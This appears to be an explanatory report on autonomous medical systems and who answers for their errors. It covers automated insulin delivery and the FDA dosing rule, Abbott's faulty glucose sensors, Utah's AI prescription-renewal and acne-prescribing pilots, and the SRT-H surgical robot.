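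The rate of severe lows was higher with the iLet, but with 13 episodes in all, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A low counted as severe if the person couldn't think clearly and needed someone else's help. The trial was too small to show that the iLet causes no more of these episodes than usual care. The sensor data are more reassuring, since time below 54 mg/dL was practically the same in both groups.

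Participants using the iLet also had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, against 2 in the other group, and nearly all came from failures of the tube that carries insulin under the skin. The protocol required reports of these failures only from the iLet group, so the comparison means little. But the user still has physical work to do, because the machine can't replace a blocked tube.

Two children's blood sugar stayed high for long periods even though the iLet was giving them the most insulin its algorithm allowed. Because the maker's cap prevented the device from giving more, their doctors prescribed additional injections of long-acting insulin.

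The trial was unblinded and short, and two of its authors oversaw it while employees and shareholders of Beta Bionics. Later evidence has added little. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, pooled four trials and found similar improvements in glucose. But all four lasted 13 weeks, and Russell and colleagues had published results for adults and children both separately and together, so the analysis may count some people more than once.

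The FDA cleared the iLet in May 2023, as BioWorld reported. In September, its maker announced that it had submitted a new algorithm to the FDA with three "algorithm experiences", intended to make treatment more customisable (Beta Bionics, 2026). If the user or doctor picks among them, that person takes back part of the responsibility for a bad fit.

### Dosing without meal announcements

The next step is to remove the need for meal announcements. This is difficult because insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly, so people normally take it before they eat. Without an announcement, the machine can detect a meal only from rising glucose, and must then give a lot of insulin quickly and stop in time. It needs more latitude in dosing than a hybrid system, and has more opportunity to respond to a false rise.

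The most informative trial so far, CLOSE-IT, used software that patients had written. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports its preliminary results. All the adults announced meals for 12 weeks, then half stopped for another 12 weeks while the others continued. Time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The lower end of that interval is equivalent to about an hour and a half less in range each day. Because both groups used the same system, the trial isolates the effect of the announcements, which a comparison with ordinary pump treatment can't do.

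The French firm Diabeloop (2026) reports similar figures for its own system, with time in range falling by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points on days when users announce nothing. In its trial of 49 adolescents, time in range without announcements was almost 6 points lower than with them, but almost 14 points higher than under usual treatment. The FDA cleared the firm's DBLG2 algorithm, with optional announcements, in December 2025.

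In Europe, CamDiab, a company in Cambridge, received approval for a similar algorithm, according to its *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026). It launched in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on September 1, after almost 1,200 selected users had tried it, according to CamDiab and mylife Diabetes Care's *CamDiab und mylife Diabetes Care läuten eine neue Ära im Diabetesmanagement ein*. MiniMed, formerly part of Medtronic, tested its Vivera algorithm in 24 adults over three three-week phases, according to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*. In November, MiniMed (2026) still described its fully closed-loop technology as investigational.

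A machine can make dosing decisions for its users and still let them intervene. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* describes a trial of the Cambridge system in which participants didn't announce meals. They could still set the glucose target anywhere from about 80 to 200 mg/dL and use "Boost" and "Ease Off" buttons to raise or lower delivery temporarily. iLet users are asked to announce meals but can't change the dose. The Cambridge design seems better for consent because users who feel that something is wrong can act on it.

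Rayhan Lal, a Stanford endocrinologist who doses his own insulin without announcing meals to his system, told MedTech Dive in June 2026 that "fully closed loop" is a misnomer. He still has to tell the system before he goes for a run, and many pumps need the user's help when a sensor fails. He also wants trials to record what people do to avoid low blood glucose. If an aggressive algorithm keeps glucose in range only because its user keeps eating sweets, she is doing part of the machine's work, which the glucose figures won't show. In favour of these systems, Lal points out that people often take mealtime insulin late or forget it, so an algorithm that reacts within half an hour may do worse than a perfect user and still do better than most real ones. Isaacs (October 2026) discussed in *Diabetes Dialogue* a new framework from the research charity Breakthrough T1D that sets standards for calling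 a system fully closed-loop.

People with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond to it poorly, may gain at least as much. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults. Automated delivery raised the share of time spent at normal glucose levels by about 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. In one small trial of full automation, 26 adults who needed dialysis were in their target glucose range 53% of the time with the machine and 38% without it, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. The one episode of severely low glucose in the machine's treatment period happened while the algorithm wasn't running.

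### The US rule for dosing algorithms

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains the US rule for insulin-dosing algorithms, 21 CFR 862.1356. The agency created the category in December 2019, when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ. Before that, a new dosing algorithm fell automatically into the highest-risk class. Later algorithms can use 510(k), a quicker route to market than premarket approval, so the bar on claims that comes with premarket approval is less likely to protect their makers.

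The rule treats the algorithm as a separate product that can work with other companies' sensors and pumps. Its maker must give the FDA:

- clinical data from the people who will use it, in realistic situations, and for each type of insulin unless there is good reason to do without;
- a study showing that intended users can operate it safely;
- performance specifications for the sensors and pumps it may connect to, and a strategy for ensuring that they meet them;
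- evidence that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns;
- a plan that assigns injury reports, complaints and investigations among the makers of the connected devices.

The label must name the compatible devices and insulins and warn against use in children unless there is evidence that such use is safe. In general, the algorithm may take readings only from sensors that meet a companion rule and send commands only to pumps that meet another.

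The rule sets no maximum dose. The maker chooses the caps and must show that the whole system performs acceptably with them. This is reasonable, because a small child and a large adult need very different amounts of insulin, but it lets the company that built the machine set the most important limit on it. The rule also requires the algorithm to operate safely when data fall outside specified bounds. That would catch a glucose reading of 2,000 but not a false reading of 200, which is plausible after lunch. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reported that the FDA, when it authorised the first algorithm, warned that wrong doses could still occur.

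The parts of one system often come from different firms. The MiniMed 780G can use a sensor made by Abbott. A trial of the Cambridge system in adolescents combined CamDiab's algorithm with an Abbott sensor and an Ypsomed pump, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*. If such a system overdoses someone, each firm may suspect the other two. For such cases, the US rule requires the algorithm to store its commands, the pump's confirmations, and any malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that the responsible firms can examine them.

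In the worked overdose, this log would show a command for 2 units and a confirmation that the pump delivered them, which would show that the pump wasn't at fault. It couldn't show that the wearer's true glucose was 120. Proving the sensor wrong would take a blood test from about the same time, or evidence from the factory. The plan assigns the job of investigating but doesn't settle who must compensate the patient, so a sensor maker could carry out every duty in it and still dispute that it owes the patient anything.

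### Abbott's faulty sensors

In November 2025 Abbott announced that its own testing had found that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave falsely low readings, and that it had fixed the manufacturing fault (Abbott, 2025). About 3 million sensors were affected, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025).

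The FDA said that by November 14, ten days before the announcement, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. FOX 13's *FDA* (2026) reported that the number of injuries had risen to 860 by January 7, 2026, with no further deaths. The figures are worldwide, and Abbott said none of the deaths occurred in the United States, according to NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors* (2025). A report that associates an injury with a sensor doesn't prove that the sensor caused it.

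The FDA warned that people who trusted a falsely low glucose reading might eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. With automated delivery, the algorithm itself would withhold the correction dose and perhaps reduce the background insulin too. CamDiab's adolescent trial used a Libre 3 sensor, so this model can be used to control a pump.

Abbott had to find the fault, repair its production, write to customers and send free replacements, and the FDA had to publicise the danger. Neither could remove a sensor from a user's arm, so each user had to find the serial number in the app or on the reader, check it and change the sensor if it was on the list. A person who had bought the system to think less about diabetes was the last safeguard against its failure, and she could not act until the warning reached her. Where another firm's algorithm used the sensor, that firm also had reason to warn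 its users, and the US rule's plan for sharing complaints exists partly for such cases. Having to check the sensor does not make the user responsible for an injury that happened before she could have known about the fault. Abbott is the obvious party to answer for that injury, because it made the sensor and was best placed to test it.

### Patients who build their own

According to Lal and colleagues, people with diabetes and their families built automated systems years before anyone could buy one. These systems connect a commercial sensor and pump through open-source software such as AAPS, Loop or Trio, which the user installs and configures. OpenAPS, the algorithm behind several of these programs, has more adjustable settings than any other.

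A woman who builds such a system for herself is the assigning party, operator and affected person, like anyone who sets her own pump, but she has also done some of the maker's work. Nobody has a better claim to decide how much latitude the machine gets. If she raises her cap from 1 unit to 3 because she is tired of high readings after dinner, the risk of severe low blood sugar is hers to accept, but a doctor who raised a patient's cap without asking would wrong that patient.

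*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared young people in British Columbia who used patient-built systems with others who used a commercial hybrid system, and found similar glucose control. The study wasn't randomised, and families who build their own systems may be unusually attentive. Lal and colleagues judge these systems safe and effective, but they have a stake, since Lal uses one and a co-author, Dana Lewis, is at OpenAPS. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* reports, however, that the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient had an accidental insulin overdose.

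Because she holds every role, she also has few people to turn to. The volunteers who wrote the code gave it away, and the pump's maker can say that she connected its pump to software it never approved. Anyone can read the code and its record of faults and repairs, whereas a commercial algorithm is often a trade secret, so she may find it easier to get an explanation than compensation. *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law* (Dickson, Bell and colleagues, 2021) concludes that it is unclear who would be liable, and to what extent, if such a system caused harm.

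The roles can also fall to different people more easily than the example suggests. A parent may build a system for a six-year-old, who can't weigh the risk and bears all of it. A driver whose homemade system lets her glucose fall to 40 mg/dL endangers people who have never heard of it. Professionals can become involved too. *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns* (Elezzabi, 2025) describes a community pharmacist who had to weigh possible liability against continuing to care for a patient with such a system.

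Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, has since developed a patient-built, open-source algorithm into Tidepool Loop, which the FDA cleared in 2023. It is now preparing a trial in which users do not announce meals to the system. As the maker of the cleared version, Tidepool must handle users' complaints and report injuries. Someone who builds her own version can turn to people on an online forum, who may well answer faster but have no duty to answer.

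## Utah's trials of prescribing by software

An automated insulin system adjusts a drug that a doctor has already prescribed. In January 2026 Utah announced that software from Doctronic, a health technology company, would take over part of the prescribing itself. A patient whose prescription has run out can ask a chatbot to renew it. At first a doctor checks every renewal, but the plan is for most to reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them.

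State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed relief from Utah's rules. It got this through a *regulatory mitigation agreement* with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Under such an agreement, the state stops enforcing particular rules against one company, for one product and a limited time, and the company accepts conditions in return. The agency that normally enforces the rules, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. The published contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, is still labeled "draft" in its heading but has electronic signatures dated October 23 and 24, 2025. It ends after 12 months unless the Office decides to continue it.

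### A renewal, step by step

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has no refills left and opens a free account on Doctronic's website. Before the chatbot discusses his prescription, the company must tell him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and where he can complain. An outside firm then checks his identity, partly to stop people from getting the same drug through several accounts.

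Next he photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and compares the name with his verified identity. If they don't match, it stops and gives him an address for technical support. Otherwise, it checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. If his bottle is for 10 milligrams but his doctor has since raised the dose to 20, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

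If the records agree, the chatbot must confirm how he takes the drug and why, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and any blood tests he should have had. The software compares his answers with clinical guidelines. If renewal looks appropriate, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to his pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. He can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the prescription came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

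The weakest step is the medical history, because so much of it comes from the patient. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not blood tests or a doctor's notes. If a hospital stopped the man's lisinopril last month because his kidneys were failing, the old prescription could still look active. He might mention this when the chatbot asks about recent illness, but a doctor with his full record wouldn't have to rely on that.

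In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to a patient's health record before a prescription could be renewed. It decided against this, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a strict rule would shut many of them out. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic ask each patient to share a record or take a free video appointment. A patient who declined both could still get the renewal, but Doctronic would note the reason for declining.

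The Office also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because such a refill covers 30 days or the last quantity dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the customer. The Office conceded this and added that a missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is mainly what Doctronic's software handles.

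### What the software may do

The software can only renew drugs on a closed list, and it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list in the contract has 192 entries, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Office later removed two, a headache drug containing butalbital and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The list contains no controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle said the company also left out all injectable drugs for safety. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

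The software has very little latitude with any one patient. An earlier prescriber has fixed the drug and the dose, so the software can only renew the prescription or refer the case. But making that choice requires much broader judgement than an insulin algorithm needs. A patient who says "I've been a bit tired lately" may have had a bad week, or a heart drug may have slowed their pulse too far. A list of permitted drugs doesn't control how the software interprets that sentence. The contract requires a hand-over when a case is complex or the information conflicts, but it describes these triggers only in general terms.

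Blood thinners show what more specific limits might look like. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the news agency AP that they can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed that before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about:

- signs of bleeding, including bleeding in the brain;
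- newly started drugs that raise the risk, such as aspirin;
- recent or planned invasive procedures.

A single "yes" answer would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last only 30 days, the patient would see a doctor at about day 90, and current blood tests would have to be on file.

These limits are much more precise than the contract's triggers. They also weaken the Office's case for leaving health records optional. The Office argued partly that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposed blood tests for several drugs still on the list.

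### Review that loosens by phase

Doctronic's renewals start under prior approval and move to review afterwards. Schedule B of the contract, which contains the company's safety plan, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, after they have gone |

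The company has described the second phase differently. In January, its other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fortune that after the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, doctors would check a random 10%. Fierce Healthcare also reported a 10% sample for phase two. Going straight to a 10% sample would skip the stage in which doctors check every renewal for a thousand patients. The company signed Schedule B, and the state's description in April matches it, so this report treats the stricter version as the rule.

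The state now moves each group of drugs to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only if the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agrees, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because under the old rule 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets could have qualified the software to renew blood thinners without a doctor's advance check. If the groups are the nine drug classes listed in the contract, all nine will reach phase two only after doctors have checked at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

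Even so, 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). After 1,250 cases without one, the limit would be about 0.24%, or roughly one in 400.

Checking only a sample of renewals is weaker still. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the software issues 10,000. A 10% sample would be expected to include one of the ten dangerous renewals, but has about a 35% chance of including none. For a 5% sample, that chance is about 60%. Complaints and reports from pharmacists might reveal some of those the sample misses. Later review helps more here than it would with a defibrillator, because many renewed drugs cause harm over weeks, which can leave a doctor time to spot a mistake and phone the patient.

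Schedule B also sets no pass mark for what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software. Utah's later agreements do set one. For Legion Health, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that doctors' rate of agreement must exceed 98% over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000.

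### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, all from phase one. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information on the rest, which a second doctor also reviewed. In total, at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. The software escalated the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought 69% of these escalations were right and the rest too cautious.

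For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

- The software recommends renewing 720. The first doctor agrees with about 655, and the second accepts about 43 more.
- Neither doctor accepts the remaining 22 or so.
- The software escalates 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

The 22 matter most for the later phases, because such renewals would then go straight to a pharmacy. Not all of them would cause harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress page from about three months into the trial, reports that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office by then.

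The figures are still weak evidence, partly because the sample is small. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, which wants to reach the next phase. They judged each case on the information the software had collected, so they couldn't easily tell if it had failed to ask a necessary question or if the patient had left out a diagnosis.

The 97% agreement rate is also skewed upward, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also rechecked the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, gives a fairer comparison by reporting that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors working from the same incomplete history can agree and both be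 wrong.

Doctronic would have failed Legion's test with either the first doctor's 91% or the 97%, though the two companies may count agreement differently. The state has started an independent evaluation but apparently hasn't published any results yet.

There was less evidence before the launch. Doctronic has often cited 99.2% agreement with doctors, a figure from its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. That figure is for treatment plans, and the diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

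Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates unnecessarily. That would save patients trouble, but unless the software also gets better at telling the cases apart, it would approve some that it now rightly escalates. The existing results would also no longer describe the system in use.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

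The state refused the next day. The two agencies replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal before it went out, so the programme was already operating at the standard of care.

This was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it didn't address the board's objection to the later phases, which are the point of the trial. The state has since made some concessions by tightening the drug list, setting up a joint working group with the board and starting the outside evaluation.

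The board's position also carries a risk. If the man with high blood pressure can't get an appointment for six weeks, he may go without his tablets. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that links patients not taking their medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, which include cost as well as running out of refills, so software could prevent only part of it. The Office said in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

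*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum, raises a less obvious risk. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see a patient, and they check for other problems during the visit. A patient who renews online for a year may miss a visit at which a doctor would have found a new illness, and a count of wrong renewals would not include that missed diagnosis.

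### Who answers under the agreement

Suppose that in phase three the software renews apixaban for a woman who has developed a stomach ulcer, and she nearly bleeds to death. Doctronic made and runs the software. It also fills most of the role of assigning party, because it proposed the drug list and the safety plan, though the state reviewed and approved both. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal.

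As long as Doctronic keeps to the contract, the Division won't act against it for unlicensed practice. Under the same contract, anyone harmed, including the woman, keeps every legal remedy against the company, which is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Doctronic must also *indemnify* the Office and the Division, meaning that it bears the cost of any claims against them that arise from its work. So the two agencies that decided how much the software may do have passed the financial risk of that decision to the company. That seems fair for a coding error, but less obviously fair if the mistake was to allow blood thinners on the list, which was partly the state's decision.

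A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, including those that no doctor has read. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Office describes this doctor as the practitioner accountable for the order and says the licensing standards for such doctors are unchanged. But the Division, which would normally enforce those standards, agreed in the contract not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role was to be the named prescriber.

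The promise covers only a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient or with another health care provider, presumably because a doctor who treats someone should meet the usual standards. The effect is a little perverse, since a named doctor who phones a patient to check on a worrying renewal has less protection from discipline than one who never looks at the renewal.

The injured woman could still sue the named doctor, but the doctor could reply that she never saw the case. On Baum and colleagues' view, whoever wrote the rules for when the software must hand over a case should explain to the woman what went wrong. The contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point, so somebody should be able to find out whether the chatbot asked about bleeding and what the woman replied.

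The contract with the state preserved her remedies against the company, but Doctronic's terms of service took some of them away. According to the Office's memorandum, Doctronic claimed in those terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now says that companies in its trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. This was the right correction, but it came more than six months after the state signed the contract.

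Doctronic also has a malpractice insurance policy that covers the AI. The Office requires companies in its trials to carry such insurance or insure themselves. An outside policy protects patients better, because a young company that insures itself can pay only while it has money. But an insurer generally pays only once somebody has established that the company is liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled when such a company would be liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

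### State or federal authority

Utah can suspend only its own rules, not federal ones. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives told AP that they consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state authority. Some experts think the software falls under the FDA's authority because it directly affects medical decisions. The executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and the agency said it had not authorised any AI chatbots.

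The experts seem to have the better argument. Software that decides whether a patient keeps taking a blood thinner affects treatment at least as directly as many programs the FDA does review. Doctronic also launched without evidence on renewals comparable to the clinical data the agency requires for insulin algorithms. But the dispute may have no practical effect for some time, because the FDA has indicated it will take a hands-off approach under the current administration.

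A separate federal law requires a prescription for certain drugs, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists it among the constraints that a state can't alter. This may be one reason a licensed doctor's name stays on every order. The FDA's absence helps injured patients in one way: because the software has no premarket approval, its maker can't use the defence that protected Medtronic in *Riegel*.

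### Nolla: choosing a treatment

In October 2026 Utah announced three more trials. The one that goes furthest beyond Doctronic's is by Nolla Health, a start-up whose app treats mild to moderate acne in adults. A patient pays about $5 a month, answers a medical questionnaire and uploads photographs of her face from five angles. The software scores the acne's severity and picks a treatment from a list of eight, all applied to the skin (Vohnoutka, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*). The patient does not need a previous prescription from a doctor.

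The app may not prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne medicine. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that patients check in every week and that those who aren't improving go to a clinician (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

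| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the drug | An earlier prescriber | The software |
| Permitted drugs | About 190 | Eight, all for the skin |
| What the software decides | Whether to renew or refer | How severe the acne is, and which treatment to give |
| Checked in advance | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 100 patients, by two doctors each |
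| Pass mark | None in the contract | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions |
| Final phase | 5–10% sample | At least 10% sample |

Doctronic's software can handle far more drugs than Nolla's, but it has less choice in how to treat each patient. It can only accept or refer one drug at one dose, whereas Nolla's can choose among eight treatments and also makes the assessment on which the choice depends. Utah has allowed Nolla's software this latitude for a condition where mistakes usually do little harm. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, described acne as common and comparatively low risk in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Doctronic's renewal system is more dangerous in the worst case, despite its narrower choice, because a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill, while the wrong acne cream will usually cause sore skin or do nothing.

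Nolla's contract is also stricter about evidence. If doctors agreed with the software only 90% of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching the 95% mark over 100 cases. Nolla claims over 96% agreement in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The rule on missed exclusions is a weaker test than it appears, because only a few of the first hundred patients may be pregnant or have severe acne, and the app could catch all of those and still miss the next one. The app also relies on patients to say whether they are pregnant. After a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to having doctors review every prescription.

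Nolla's software has more latitude than Doctronic's, which changes who answers for a bad choice. If Doctronic's software renews the wrong drug, the doctor who first prescribed it may share the blame. No earlier doctor is involved if Nolla's software mistakes another skin disease for acne, and in the later phases no doctor will have looked at the photographs before the prescription goes out. Responsibility for the error then falls almost entirely on the company and the doctors who approved its list and rules.

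Fadul hopes to offer the service to patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. Software that chose among contraceptive pills would have about as much latitude as it has now, but the consequences of a bad choice would be far more serious because some pills raise the risk of blood clots. A good record with acne creams would be little evidence that the software could choose contraceptives safely.

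## Robots that plan their own steps, from surgery to language-model control

Nolla's software picks from eight acne treatments that people listed in advance. Nobody could write a list like that for a surgeon's movements, because organs differ between patients and shift during an operation. In *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (Krywko, 2025), the roboticist Ji Woong Kim says that older autonomous surgical robots mostly ran programs that dictated every movement, like the arms that weld cars. Newer robots learn their movements from recordings of people at work, or take instructions from a language model that works out the steps. Makers can't predict exactly how these robots will move, so they have to limit them in some other way.

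### A planner that issues instructions in words

SRT-H is software that runs a da Vinci, a surgical robot that surgeons normally control by hand from a console. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it to do one part of a gallbladder removal: closing two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, with clips and then cutting them. They divided the work into 17 steps.

Two models share the job. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how. Every three seconds, a planner takes the last five images from the endoscope (the camera that films the operation) and produces:

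- the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube";
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct an error;
- a correction, such as "move right arm to the right", from 18 possible kinds of motion.

The second model receives the step if the flag is "no" and the correction if it is "yes". It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of arm movement. Then the planner runs again.

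If the gripper closes beside the gallbladder and catches nothing, the next images show it empty. The flag should then change to "yes" and the instruction to something like "move the left gripper closer to me". Once the gripper is in place, the flag goes back to "no" and the robot tries the step again. The *SRT-H* (2025) project page has video of a riskier error, in which the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once and a correction makes it clip only one.

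To train the robot, the team recorded about 17 hours of the procedure on tissue from 34 pigs. In some recordings, the operator deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to get out of it. Without these examples, the model would have had little to imitate when something went wrong.

Recovering from mistakes matters more in longer tasks. If a robot got each of 17 steps right 99% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish the sequence 84% of the time. At 97% per step, it would finish 60% of the time.

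### Eight gallbladders from dead pigs

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training. The robot completed all 17 steps on each without anyone correcting its movements, though people loaded the clips and changed the tools. Each organ took roughly five minutes, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* (2025). The robot corrected itself about six times per organ, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

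All eight organs had been removed from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot coped when the team added red dye to imitate blood, but dye on a surface is easier to handle than blood pooling over the tube the robot has to clip. The wrist cameras were also too bulky for the small ports used in keyhole surgery. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, so Axel Krieger, a senior member of the team, was too generous in calling the result "really a full procedure".

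In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but took about 41% longer. The small sample seems a much bigger problem than the slowness, because a robot that failed on 31% of organs would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on eight in a row.

The planner picked the right next step 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. It issues about 100 instructions in five minutes, so at those rates about three would name the wrong step. A new instruction arrives three seconds later, which is soon enough to correct an arm that has drifted slightly off course, but no later instruction can undo a cut through the wrong tube.

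### Levels of autonomy in surgery

Researchers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* defines the upper levels in detail, and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* summarises the levels of 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | FDA-cleared robots |
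|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Steadies or relays the surgeon's own movements | 86% |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon has defined | Includes AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes several plans, then carries out the one the surgeon approves | 6% |
| 4, high autonomy | Selects the plan itself, carries it out once the surgeon approves, and can ask for help | None |
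| 5, full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | None |

ZME Science puts SRT-H at level 4, which looks too high. A level 4 robot selects a plan for the particular patient, but SRT-H's designers chose the 17 steps it followed on every organ. Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy".

The scale mostly measures who chooses the plan, but a robot can also have freedom in how it carries the plan out. SRT-H had almost no control over the plan but a great deal over the path of its instruments. Patients already give surgeons this second kind of freedom. Someone who agrees to a gallbladder removal accepts that the surgeon will decide where to grip, and doesn't expect to be asked about each clip. A robot that changed the plan halfway through, for example by removing more tissue than the surgeon had discussed, would go beyond that agreement.

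### Operations on live animals

Robots had operated on live animals before SRT-H, but with more preparation. STAR, an earlier robot from Krieger's group, stitched bowel together in four live pigs in 2022. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In 2025 a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported that its system, without such task-specific engineering, had held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal.

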